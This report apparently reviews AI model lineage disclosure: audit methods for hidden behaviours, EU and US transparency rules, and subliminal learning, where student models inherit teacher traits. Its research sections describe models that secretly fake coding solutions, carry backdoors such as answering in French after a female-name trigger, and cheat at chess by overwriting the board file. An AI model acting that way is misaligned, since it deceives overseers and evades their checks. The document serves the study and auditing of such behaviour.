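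Interpretability could get around this if the trait leaves traces in the model even when it is inactive, but the results are mixed. Some *AuditBench* models express scepticism about AI regulation only when discussing specific legislation. For one version, the investigator found this trait in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a tool that breaks the model's activations into recognisable concepts. It found the trait in 15 of 16 runs with each of two tools that only prompt the model in unusual ways.

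### Using ancestry to test better

Supporters of records reply that auditors can use a model's ancestry to decide where to look. Friedman and Leiserson say that most cybersecurity programmes start by identifying components, and Friedman told CyberScoop that they don't claim an AIBOM will solve every security problem with AI.

*AuditBench* gives this reply some support. Sheshadri and colleagues found that investigators often had the relevant evidence but failed to think of the right explanation. In one case, a model secretly faked solutions to impossible coding problems. The tool showed concepts related to programming competitions, but the investigators asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the faking. If someone had already caught an ancestor faking solutions, the investigators could have used a lineage record to choose the right test.

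Some of the most promising audit methods also require knowing a model's base. An introspection adapter works on fine-tunes of the base model it was built for. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* presents a method that subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tune's and isolates the main direction of change. An auditor who doesn't know the base would have to identify it first.

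These methods are better at finding what fine-tuning added than what the base model already had. Subtracting the base removes anything the two models share, including flaws. Shenoy and colleagues tested the same problem with their adapters. The model described a hidden behaviour in 22–26% of responses when they added the behaviour after training the adapter, but in 8–10% when it was already in the base. Such tools may therefore find new traits more easily than inherited ones, which are the main concern of people who want lineage records.

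Supporters of testing can answer that the methods are improving quickly. In one model family, models with Shenoy and colleagues' adapters described held-out behaviours of familiar kinds 37.7% of the time at the smallest size tested and 77.3% at the largest. The *AuditBench* investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a stronger one might make better use of the same tools. The model-diffing paper also has a second method that can work without the base model, by comparing against another model with safety instructions. And somebody usually has to test an ancestor before its flaws can appear in a lineage record.

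None of these audits isolated the value of knowing a model's ancestors. Researchers could measure it by planting a trait in a teacher model, training several students on its output, and mixing them with students of a harmless teacher. All auditors would receive the students, and half would also receive each student's lineage and a list of its ancestors' known problems. If the auditors with records found clearly more of the inherited traits without raising more false alarms, that would favour records. If both groups found nearly all of the traits, including those that appear only under rare conditions, the safety argument for requiring records would be much weaker. If both groups missed most of them, regulators would have little reason to rely on either records or testing.

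## The case for different disclosures to regulators, customers and the public

An auditor can use a lineage record without anyone else seeing it. Developers could therefore give authorities and independent auditors a model's full ancestry in confidence, give customers who build on the model the subset they need, and publish a summary for everyone else.

A hypothetical company sells a model that writes up hospital visits. It fine-tuned an open-weight base model on 40,000 sample notes written by another firm's hosted model, and used an unreleased in-house model to score the notes and discard the worst. A regulator would receive all of this, with versions and dates. A software firm building on the model would receive the base model's name and version, and a promise to pass on news of any flaws. The public would learn the base model's name and that much of the training data was synthetic. It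 is harder to decide who should learn the hosted model's name, because there are good reasons to tell all three groups and the company may not want to tell any of them.

### Why the audiences might need different things

Helen Toner leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board. Her April 2026 *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026) compares sharing information about advanced AI with the public, the government and outside auditors. She argues that telling the public does most to close the gap between what companies and outsiders know, but is a poor choice for commercially sensitive or security-sensitive details. Telling the government suits matters such as whether a model can help build weapons. An outside auditor can work in the company's offices under a non-disclosure agreement, so the information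 mostly stays under the company's control.

Trade secrets are the main reason for not publishing everything. A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Publishing a trade secret destroys it permanently, but a company can file it confidentially with a regulator without losing it. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that trade secrets in a pesticide maker's safety data were property protected by the Constitution, and that the government might owe compensation for disclosing data it had promised to keep confidential. It owed nothing for data the company had submitted when the law already allowed disclosure. A lineage law that sets out in advance who will see what is therefore legally safer than one that publishes records filed in confidence.

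The name of an open-weight base model in a lineage record has a weak claim to being a trade secret, since a rival can often work it out by comparing weights. The name of a teacher model has a stronger claim. Toner observes that the valuable secrets of AI training often fit in a few sentences, and "we generated our reasoning data with this model, then filtered it with that one" could be one of those sentences. But developers do sometimes name teachers. Google has said publicly that it distils its Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models. A developer has more to lose by naming a competitor's model, because the competitor's terms of service may forbid using it as a teacher.

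Toner told the senators that intellectual-property concerns "must not be used as an excuse" for withholding information that could help governments and the public understand and reduce risks. Supporters of lineage records can cite that principle, but her testimony doesn't mention lineage or settle whether it should be disclosed. She wants companies to share test results, the goals that developers train models to pursue, the reasons developers think their safety measures are adequate, data on how far AI is automating AI research, and whistleblowers' reports. She says these overlap very little with trade secrets, and she puts architectural details, training recipes and full datasets in a more sensitive group. A base model's name seems closer to the first group and a detailed account of distillation closer to the second, which is roughly where a tiered system would divide them.

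Security is another reason to keep some disclosures confidential. Someone who finds a prompt that breaks a popular base model could use a public register to find every product built on it, just as the clinic's security team could. But a confidential register would itself be worth stealing. Toner notes that sensitive information already sits inside AI companies, where spies can get at it, and that a fair comparison should consider how securely the recipient would store it. A list of teacher models would be much safer on a government's classified network than on a public website.

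The last reason is that different audiences need different details. An auditor looking for an inherited trait needs the version numbers of three ancestor models, but a patient has no use for them. The customer tier is harder to design. A small supplier can give its dozen customers a list under a confidentiality agreement, but a company with a million customers can't keep secret what it tells all of them, so for the largest developers, telling customers may amount to telling the public.

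### What outsiders could not check

If only a regulator sees the full record, only the regulator can notice if it is false. A researcher who suspects that a model has a parent the developer hasn't publicly named can test whether the two models are related, but can't tell whether the developer lied about the parent, omitted it by mistake or declared it to the regulator in confidence. When developers publicly name their models' ancestors, anyone with access to the models can look for evidence against the claim.

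A regulator would also need to be competent, adequately staffed and willing to confront large companies. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports, FAR.AI and other organisations argued that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow" and asked for mandatory, independent audits. The letter is about safety in general, not lineage, but the same argument applies to confidential lineage records, which are little better than internal ones if nobody independent inspects them.

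Confidentiality also makes it harder to act on discoveries. Suppose a university researcher finds that a certain teacher model passes on a dangerous trait. The researcher could use a public record to look up its student models and test them the same day. If the record were confidential, the researcher would have to tell the regulator, which would then have to search its files and contact the developers. That could work well, much as product-safety agencies handle recalls, but only if the regulator already holds the records in a searchable form.

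Public summaries can reduce the problem without revealing everything. If a developer must at least disclose that it has withheld a teacher model's name, outsiders know what to ask about. Whistleblower protections, which Toner recommends, would help expose false filings, since the engineers who trained a model know where its data came from.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closest to this arrangement. Article 53 gives providers of general-purpose AI models separate duties towards authorities, customers and the public. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model generally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train and can generate language, images or video.

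The provider must keep technical documentation and give it to authorities on request. Annex XI lists the minimum contents, including the model's architecture and size, the training methods, the main design choices, the computing power used, and the "type and provenance" of the data, along with how the provider obtained and selected it. Annex XII sets out a shorter list for companies that build the model into their own products, covering what the model can do, how to integrate it, its licence, and again the type and provenance of the data. The Act protects trade secrets in both cases, and officials who receive the documentation must keep it confidential.

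Neither annex specifically mentions base models or teacher models. A careful provider would treat a teacher model as part of the data's provenance and describe fine-tuning as a training method, but a less careful one could write only "synthetic data".

The Commission's code of practice for these models, published in July 2025, is more specific. Its documentation form has an entry for "model dependencies", where a provider names any general-purpose model that it modified. Authorities and customers both receive that entry, but only authorities receive the information on the models and methods used to generate synthetic data. This is very nearly the tiered system described above, because customers learn the base model but only regulators learn the teacher. Signing the code is voluntary, though, and a provider can comply with the Act in another way.

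The public gets a summary of the training content, which providers must write using a Commission template. The template is mostly about data: the main public datasets, whether the provider licensed private ones, the most heavily scraped web domains, and whether it used customers' data. It also covers descent from other models, whether through modification or synthetic data. A provider that modified an existing general-purpose model must name that model and link to any summary of it. A provider that generated synthetic data, or had someone generate it, must name the general-purpose models used if they are on the market. It must describe any other models used, including its own unreleased ones, in general terms.

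The binding EU text that is clearest about lineage is therefore the template for the public document, although a tiered system would normally put the most detail in the regulator's copy. A developer that follows the annexes literally and ignores the code might tell the public more about its teacher models than it tells the authorities. The practical effect may be small, because the Commission presumably reads the three sets of documents together. But European rules already require developers to publicly name teacher models that are on the market, which weakens the argument that naming a teacher is too sensitive for a public document.

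The template still leaves gaps. Its synthetic-data section covers only data made by the provider or on its behalf. If a provider downloads a public dataset that someone else produced with a chatbot, the dataset belongs under another heading and the chatbot may go unnamed. The same is true of model output in scraped web pages. A model's summary also names only its direct ancestors, so a reader has to trace its ancestry one generation at a time and has to stop at the first ancestor that has no summary.

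The biggest gap is in who has to comply. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight per token, so training a model with seven billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10²³ operations, and the threshold for modifying it is 2.1 × 10²³. Fine-tuning all its weights on 100 million tokens takes about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations, or one fifty-thousandth of the threshold. Merging and quantizing would almost never reach it.

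If the modifier doesn't know how much computing power the original took, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of the 10²³ figure, which is far more than a typical fine-tune uses. A modifier that exceeds the threshold has to document only its own changes, including any new training data. The Act therefore requires records of the ancestry of a small number of large models, but of very little that happens to them afterwards. Most of the fine-tunes, merges and repackaged copies on Hugging Face almost certainly fall outside it.

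A provider that publishes a model's weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to prepare the documentation for authorities or customers, unless the model is powerful enough for the Act to class it as a systemic risk. The provider still has to publish the training summary. For many of the base models that other developers use most, that summary is the only one of these documents the Act requires.

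These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments, mainly to postpone the rules for high-risk AI systems, but these did not remove the Article 53 duties.

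Since providers hand over the technical documentation only on request, the Commission has no standing register of model ancestry to search. If a flaw were found in a teacher model, officials could read the public summaries, but they would have to ask each provider for anything more. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act similarly has software makers keep an SBOM for authorities to request. A regulator that relies on requests can investigate a particular company well, but it can't quickly find out which models a new flaw affects.

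### California's training-data law

California chose a single audience. AB 2013, the Generative Artificial Intelligence Training Data Transparency Act, has required developers since 1 January 2026 to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets on their websites. It covers generative systems that Californians can use and that came out, or changed substantially, in or after 2022. The summary has twelve parts:

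1. the sources or owners of the datasets
2. how the datasets serve the system's purpose
3. the number of data points, which can be a range or an estimate
4. the types of data points
5. whether copyright, trademark or patent protects any of the data
6. whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets
7. whether they contain personal information
8. whether they contain aggregate information about consumers
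9. whether the developer cleaned or modified them, and why
10. when the data was collected
11. when the developer first used the datasets
12. whether the developer used synthetic data generation

The twelfth heading is the only one that relates to training on another model's outputs, and a developer can satisfy it with a yes or no. The developer may explain why it needed the synthetic data but doesn't have to name the model that produced it. A developer might name that model as a "source" under the first heading, though the law doesn't clearly require this. No heading covers base models.

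California's law applies to far more companies than the EU's one-third rule. Sharron, Waldmann Agarwal and Fattal (2026), in *Exploring California's Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act*, point out that it covers companies that substantially modify or fine-tune someone else's model. Such a company must summarise the datasets used to develop its system, but the law doesn't make clear whether these include the base model's training data. If they do, the company probably has to refer readers to the original developer, which reveals the base model. If they don't, it can describe its few thousand fine-tuning examples and omit the base model. Lawmakers could remove the doubt by adding a heading for the base model, which a fine-tuner could easily fill in.

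Enforcement is uncertain. The statute sets no penalties of its own and has no explicit exemption for trade secrets, according to The Fashion Law's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation Tracker*. Sharron and colleagues discuss possible enforcement through California's Unfair Competition Law, a general statute against unlawful business practices. They advise companies to audit the provenance of their training data. Such audits would be a useful effect of the law even if the published summaries contained little detail.

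xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued to block the law in December 2025. It argued that forced publication would take its trade secrets without compensation, which is the *Monsanto* argument, and would also violate its right to free speech. In March 2026, a federal judge declined to suspend the law while the case continued, partly because xAI had not shown in enough detail what secrets it would lose. The ruling doesn't decide whether a more demanding law would survive. "We used synthetic data" reveals much less than a list of teacher models with dates, and a company could probably describe the harm from publishing that list more concretely.

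Three newer state laws on advanced AI, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315, mainly cover how the largest developers manage catastrophic risks and report serious incidents. None makes naming a model's ancestors a central duty, but SB 53 does require different disclosures for different audiences. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. They may redact trade secrets from what they publish if they describe and justify the redactions, and they must keep the unredacted text for five years. A lineage law could copy these provisions almost word for word. The Illinois law requires annual independent audits from 2028, and an auditor with a broad enough mandate could ask about ancestry, even though the public would never see the answer.

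The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered some models because developers had distilled them from a frontier model, even if the new model took much less computing power to train. A regulator applying such a definition has to find out which model the developer distilled before it can tell whether the law applies.

### Proposals in Congress

The clearest lineage clause for ordinary commercial models is in the *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026*, a bipartisan bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in March as H.R. 8094. It would have the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, write disclosure rules for large models. The rules would cover companies whose models had more than 10 million monthly users or downloads, took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, or could perform tasks that posed a significant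 risk to security, civil rights or public health.

The company would publish a summary of its data sources, a broad description of the data's size and composition, an overview of past edits to the model, test results and other information. It would post a readable version for consumers on its website, and the FTC would host a machine-readable one. Some material would go only to the FTC, including personal data and anything that would compromise the model's cybersecurity. Companies could redact information for security or to comply with federal law, but would have to identify and briefly justify each redaction. The bill does not allow redactions to protect trade secrets, so it is stricter than SB 53 on that point.

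Under the lineage clause, a company whose model is "derived from or built upon" another covered company's model would have to link to the disclosures for that base model and disclose any significant changes. Anyone could follow the links from one model to the next, and no company would have to copy an ancestor's whole record.

The wording leaves some large gaps in that chain, however. The link is mandatory only if the base model complies with the rules, so a company that built on a badly documented model would have nothing to link to and no clear duty to name it. The bill exempts fully open-source models but doesn't define the term. If the term includes popular open-weight models, many of the most common ancestors would be left out. The clause covers models built on another "through the use of an application programming interface" (API), the channel through which software sends queries to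 a hosted model. That might mean a product that calls the base model whenever someone uses it, or it might also mean a student model trained on answers collected through the API. The FTC would have to decide, and the second reading would extend the clause to teacher models.

*Jacobs, Beyer, Lawler Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Promote AI Foundation Model Transparency* (2026), from Representative Sara Jacobs' office, gives the sponsors' reason for the bill: the public generally can't find out what data foundation models learned from or how developers trained and tested them. Representative Don Beyer, who consulted industry while working on the bill, takes a moderate position on how much to require. Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* quotes him as wanting "some insight into how they're being trained". The FTC would enforce the rules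 with its existing powers, and Alston Privacy, a law firm's blog, notes that the bill creates no new penalties.

The Senate's main disclosure bill seems to deal less with ancestry. In September 2026, Senators Chris Coons, Katie Britt, Brian Schatz and James Lankford, two Democrats and two Republicans, proposed the bill, which Targeted News Service identifies as the AI Systems Transparency Act. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reports that the FTC would enforce it against certain AI companies. *Sen. Britt backs bipartisan AI transparency legislation* (Walter, 2026) describes public disclosures about user data, safeguards and risks, all of which concern the finished product more than the models behind it. In an earlier letter, released by the Office of Senator Britt, the same four senators compared companies' published model reports to nutrition labels and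 said that outside evaluators rely on the reports. The comparison is apt, since a nutrition label describes the finished food but doesn't name the suppliers of its ingredients.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) addresses ancestry through the use of AI to develop new models. Its October 2026 framework would give Washington a closer look at that work, DiMolfetta reported. In August, ARI (2026) had similarly called for federal visibility into the models that companies use internally and into the growing automation of AI research. Both proposals direct disclosure to the government, which suits information that companies would be reluctant to publish.

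The framework could cover a kind of influence that lineage records miss. The *Technical primer* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains that AI agents now write code and run experiments for the next generation of models, and that each generation shapes the next more as agents do more of this work. Suppose an agent chooses which documents go into a training set but writes none of them. Its preferences could affect the resulting model, even though it is neither the base model nor a teacher in the usual sense. A record that lists only weights and outputs would omit the agent, but a disclosure about AI's role in development might include it.

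Copyright bills focus on training data. The proposed CLEAR Act, for example, would require developers to tell the Register of Copyrights, before releasing a model, which copyrighted works they trained it on, and the register would keep a public database. The bill would also apply to models already on the market, according to PYMNTS's *Senators Introduce Bill to Require Disclosure of AI* (2026). But the bill could easily miss data that reached a model through a teacher model. A student model trained entirely on a teacher's answers might have no copyrighted works to declare, even if the teacher was trained on thousands of novels.

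Another copyright bill, backed by Representative Madeleine Dean, would let copyright holders use subpoenas to find out whether a developer trained on their work. According to The Fashion Law, a court would presume that a developer that failed to comply had trained on the work, unless the developer proved otherwise, and could penalise people who sought subpoenas in bad faith. A similar rule in a lineage law could help with the problem of unchecked records. A company with reason to think that a competitor had copied its model, or a hospital with reason to suspect that a model had a dangerous ancestor, could demand an answer about that one model without seeing the rest of the record.

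The table below shows what each measure requires. It also includes Bynum's proposed amendment on Pentagon purchases, the only one of these proposals that uses the words "model lineage".

| Measure | Who must tell whom | Base models | Teachers | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, technical documentation | Providers of general-purpose models tell authorities, on request; most open-source models exempt | Not specified in the Act; named under the voluntary code | Not specified in the Act; covered by the voluntary code | Type, provenance, selection and curation |
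| EU AI Act, customer documentation | The same providers tell companies that build on the model | Not specified in the Act; named under the voluntary code | Not specified | Type, provenance and curation |
| EU AI Act, training summary | Providers tell the public; open-source models included | Named, if the provider modified a general-purpose model already on the market | Named if on the market; otherwise described | Main sources, including the most-scraped domains |
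| California AB 2013 | Developers and substantial modifiers tell the public | Not required | Only whether they used synthetic data | Twelve-part summary |
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | Large developers tell the public and the state | No specific duty | No specific duty | No specific duty |
| H.R. 8094 (proposed) | Large developers tell the public, with some details only for the FTC | Link to the base's disclosures, if it complies | Unclear | Summary of sources, size and composition |
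| AI Systems Transparency Act (proposed) | Certain AI companies tell the public | Not a reported focus | Not a reported focus | User data |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation framework (proposed) | AI companies tell the federal government | Not its focus | Possibly, as part of AI's role in development | Not its focus |
| CLEAR Act (proposed) | Developers tell the Register of Copyrights, which tells the public | Not its focus | Not its focus | Copyrighted works |
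| Bynum amendment (proposed) | Contractors tell the Pentagon | "Model lineage", undefined | Unclear, for the same reason | "Data lineage", undefined |

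## What a student model picks up from its teacher

Whether developers should have to name teacher models depends partly on what a student model can pick up from its teacher. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues, who introduced the term "subliminal learning", reported that a language model began naming owls as its favourite animal after training on lists of numbers another model had written. *Nature* published the work in April 2026.

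### The number experiment

The standard procedure, as Feng, Springer and colleagues describe it in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), has five steps:

1. The researchers give a model a system prompt, which is a standing instruction that comes before every conversation, such as "You love owls." This model is the teacher.
2. They show the teacher a few numbers, such as 192, 437 and 362, and ask it to continue the sequence.
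3. They discard every reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining sequences, without the owl instruction. This copy is the student.
5. They ask the student to name its favourite animal, in many different wordings, and count the owls.

Training on numbers might change a model's answers about animals for reasons unrelated to the teacher, so the experiment needs a control. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) trains a second student the same way, on numbers from a copy of the model that received no instruction. If only the owl teacher's student names owls more often, the difference must come from the instruction, even if the numbers look ordinary.

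A student can pick up its teacher's preference strongly or barely at all. Feng and colleagues trained students on 25,800 sequences from a teacher instructed to love cats. A student named cats 87% of the time when they trained it with the smallest possible adapter, and 3% of the time when they trained all its weights.

Whether an inherited trait shows up can also depend on the wording of the test. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, trained a Qwen model on numbers generated by a teacher that favoured wolves. During training, the system prompt called the student ChatGPT. With that prompt, 97.9% of the student's answers about its favourite animal mentioned wolves, compared with 0.9% under Qwen's usual prompt. An evaluator who tried only the usual prompt would have missed the inherited preference.

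The student's trait may not quite match the teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* tested 30 traits of the same kind at a time, such as 30 favourite colours. In 75.3% of 900 tests, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own, as when an emerald-loving teacher's student became more likely to name green. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) found that students of a teacher instructed to hate cats named a cat as an animal they loved in 39% of answers, compared with 42% for students of a cat-loving teacher and 8% for the original model. The dislike carried over better for crimson, which students of a crimson-hating teacher rarely named as a favourite colour. An evaluator who knew a teacher's bias would therefore have a good idea of which subject to test, but not of exactly what to look for.

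Amjith and colleagues also used their students as the component of an image generator that interprets the user's request. When asked for "My favorite cute creature", the generator drew a cat 8.9 percentage points more often with a cat student than with the original component. The student had trained only on numbers, and the part that draws had not been retrained.

### Why unrelated data can pass on a trait

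Some algebra helps explain the result, at least when the teacher and student start from the same weights. Suppose fine-tuning has changed the teacher's weights by a small amount *d*, a list with one number for each weight. Let *J*, the Jacobian, be a table of how fast each output changes as each weight increases. On any set of prompts, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about *Jd*.

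A developer then trains the student to copy those outputs, by reducing half the squared difference between them. One step of gradient descent, the basic method of training, changes the student's weights by

Δ = η*J*ᵀ*Jd*

where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. The inner product of this change with *d*, which comes from multiplying matching entries and adding up the results, shows whether the student is moving in broadly the teacher's direction:

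*d* · Δ = η*d*ᵀ*J*ᵀ*Jd* = η‖*Jd*‖²

The right-hand side is a positive number times a squared length, so it is never negative.

For example, take a model with two weights and one output. Let *J* = (1, 2) and *d* = (3, −1), so the teacher's output is higher than the student's by 1 × 3 + 2 × (−1) = 1. The student's weights then move in the direction (1, 2). The second weight moves away from the teacher's, but the direction's inner product with *d* is still positive (1). With η = 0.1, the squared distance between student and teacher falls from 10 to 9.85.

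The derivation doesn't depend on what the prompts are about. If *d* came from one small step of gradient descent towards naming owls, then moving in broadly the same direction makes the student slightly more likely to name owls, or at least no less likely, even if the prompts contain only numbers. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) describes a more general theorem that when the student and teacher share a starting point, a small enough imitation step on any data cannot make the student worse by the measure used to train the teacher.

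This guarantee is fairly weak. The inner product can be zero, or too small to affect behaviour, and the algebra applies equally to the student that named cats 87% of the time and the one that named them 3% of the time. The guarantee also holds only for steps small enough that *J* stays roughly constant. In the example, a step with η = 1 would overshoot and leave the student farther from the teacher than it started. Real training takes hundreds of steps or more, often uses sampled text instead of the outputs themselves, and usually rescales the change to each weight.

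The derivation doesn't directly cover the owl experiment either, because a teacher that has only been given an instruction has the same weights as the student, so *d* is zero. If the two models start from different weights, their Jacobians differ and the inner product can be negative. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) found much weaker transfer between different models.

### Skills, hidden rules and cheating

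A one-line instruction can make a model favour owls. Safety researchers worry more about complicated traits, such as a secret loyalty that affects a model's behaviour only in certain situations. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested four traits more complex than a preference for owls. In each test, the teacher and student were Qwen models with the same base.

| Trait | What the student learned from | Teacher | Student | Comparison |
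|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a random network's outputs | Probabilities, on 250,000 word lists and 10,000 everyday answers | R² of 0.92 | R² of 0.38 | 0.27 for a simple linear formula |
| Counting letters | Text of 11,000 everyday answers | 95.2% correct | 59.8% correct | 27.3% for the original model |
| Answering in French after a female name | Probabilities, on about 90,000 number sequences | 95.5% of prompts | 23.5% of prompts | 0.0% after a male name or no name |
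| Cheating at chess | Probabilities, on 100,000 number sequences | Nearly every game | 58.3% of games | 10.9% for the original model |

The random network was a tiny neural network that turned four whole numbers into four others. The researchers chose its 420 weights at random, so the student could not have met its rule before. They trained the teacher on 50,000 examples and then had it continue lists of words and answer everyday requests. They removed all digits and task-related words from both the text and the probabilities that the student learned to match. R² measures how much of the variation in the correct answers a model's predictions account for. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average.

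The student's score of 0.38 is its best result from three random networks. On the other two it scored 0.21 and 0.25, slightly below what a linear formula scored. The student also needed the teacher's probabilities, since one trained only on the text scored 0.00. But that student still learned to reply with four numbers, which the original model did only 0.1% of the time, so the text passed on the format even though it contained no digits.

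Letter counting is the most relevant case for someone who distils another company's hosted model, because the student saw only the teacher's text. A student trained on the original model's answers to the same 11,000 requests scored 26.6%, so the requests themselves didn't improve counting. The student trained on the teacher's answers reached 59.8% only when the researchers restricted both models' adapters to the attention layers, which relate tokens to one another. They say this restriction is not standard practice. With ordinary adapters, that student scored 44.1%.

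The French rule is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a trigger. The number sequences contained no names and no French, yet the students also answered in French after 20.2% of prompts with female names that the teacher had never seen in training. The three students ranged from 15.0% to 38.8%. The researchers had kept only the half of the sequences most characteristic of the teacher, which probably strengthened the signal. In a version with adapters of the same rank on all layers, the French rate never rose above 1%. Another student learned the rule from text alone, but needed 4.5 million sequences, 50 times as many. It answered in French after 17.0% of female names at one point and 8.5% by the end of training.

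In the chess test, a model plays an engine that it can beat only by cheating, for instance by overwriting the file that stores the board. The researchers made the teacher cheat by adding a steering vector, a fixed set of values, to its activations. They also trained control students on numbers from the unmodified model and from teachers steered in random directions. These students cheated in at most 7.3% of games, so training on numbers was not enough to cause cheating. Each student played only 64 games, but the three students of the cheating teacher cheated at similar rates of 50.0%, 62.5% and 62.5%. All three learned from the teacher's probabilities, so it is unclear whether training on text alone would have passed on the cheating.

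A company that distils its own larger model has those probabilities, while a customer of a hosted model often gets only text. Based on these experiments, subliminal transfer therefore seems a larger risk within a company than between competitors, although the counting result shows that text alone can be enough to cause it.

### Teachers that score text instead of writing it

A teacher can also influence a student without writing any of the training data. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned teachers to give one narrow kind of harmful answer, such as bad medical advice. They then trained students, which started as copies of the original safe model, on a separate set of harmless prompts. When the teacher wrote the answers, the researchers first used another model to filter out any that looked harmful.

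The researchers compared three ways of training a student model from a teacher, using Llama 3.1 8B. On average, the teachers gave harmful but coherent answers to 83.3% of test prompts, compared with 6.7% for the original model. The rate was 57.6% for students trained on the teachers' text and 71.5% for students trained to match the teachers' full probabilities. It was 67.2% for students trained by on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own answers and the teacher scores each token. When the researchers used on-policy distillation on another model, removing harmful-looking student answers before each training step made little difference.

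The harmless prompts included requests for advice, so some of the transfer may have come from faint traces of bad advice that the filter missed. When the training data was maths problems, students of the same teachers gave harmful answers much less often. The rate was 25.6% after training on text, despite over six times as many examples, but that is still well above 6.7%. In another test, the students learned the teachers' probabilities for the maths problems' reference solutions, which the teachers had not written, and gave harmful answers 21.8% of the time.

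A record of who wrote the training data would omit the teacher in some of these cases. It would list the student itself as the source of the on-policy data and a respectable maths dataset as the source of the reference solutions. To include the teacher, the record would need to list any model whose probabilities or scores the developer used in training.

A record that lists only a model's direct teacher could also miss the source of a trait. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* followed a trait through ten generations of students, each distilled from the one before. In the tenth generation, a probe of the model's activations still measured 0.575 of the original teacher's signal for the trait, and most of the loss occurred at the first step. Such a record for the tenth student would list only the ninth, which is nine generations removed from the original teacher. A signal in the activations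 doesn't necessarily affect behaviour, however.

### Steering vectors and divergence tokens

Researchers disagree about how the numbers pass on the trait. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) argues that an instruction to love owls affects the teacher much as a steering vector would. The vector makes owls more likely in answers about animals, but it also slightly changes which numbers the teacher generates, because of accidental connections inside that particular model. A student that learns to imitate the numbers learns a similar vector, and so also comes to prefer owls.

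They tested this in both the teacher and the student. They estimated the teacher's vector by averaging the difference in its activations with and without the instruction. When they removed the vector while the teacher wrote its numbers, the students acquired almost none of the trait. When they dropped the instruction and added the vector instead, students acquired the trait. Training also produced a closely matching shift in the student's activations, and reversing that shift removed more than half of the trait-related answers.

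The theory also predicts which traits will fail to transfer. Across 16 animals, the more a vector could make Qwen favour an animal, the more a student tended to pick up that preference from numbers (correlation 0.75). The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no effect on Qwen's answers, and none of those preferences transferred.

Dubiński and colleagues' results suggest that a single vector can't account for everything the student picks up. They trained a steering vector directly on the random-network task, and it matched the student on ordinary test questions. But when they added 0.5 to every input, the vector's R² fell from 0.39 to 0.11, while the student's fell only from 0.38 to 0.29. On letter counting, the best vector scored 48.8% and the student 59.8%. For counts above ten, the highest in its training data, the vector was never right, while the student was right 11.1%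 of the time. Each vector acted on only one layer of the model, so a more elaborate version of the theory might still work.

Simon Schrodi and colleagues have a different explanation, based on the data. An owl-loving teacher and a cat-loving one would continue most number sequences identically, but at a few positions one might choose 654 where the other would choose 655. Schrodi and colleagues call these divergence tokens. When they had students ignore those tokens during training, the effect disappeared according to Nief and colleagues, and mostly disappeared according to Amjith and colleagues. This would explain why filters fail, since 654 is an ordinary number that is informative only when compared with what another teacher would have written.

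The two explanations are compatible. Blank and colleagues point out that divergence tokens show where the signal is in the data, but not how the student turns it into a preference. A steering vector could cause the teacher's unusual choices at those positions, and the student could learn the vector from those choices.

An earlier theory, token entanglement, has less support. It holds that certain numbers are linked to certain animals, so that making "owl" more likely also makes "087" more likely. But Blank and colleagues report that Schrodi and colleagues still found transfer after excluding the linked tokens. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* compared several measures with the pattern of transfer in twelve settings. The effect of steering with the teacher's vector correlated with that pattern at 0.35 to 0.81, while the correlations for the two entanglement measures ranged from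 −0.13 to 0.44.

However, accidental connections inside the model seem to matter in some form. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy version as both teacher and student. The noise barely changed the model's preferences but made transfer much stronger.

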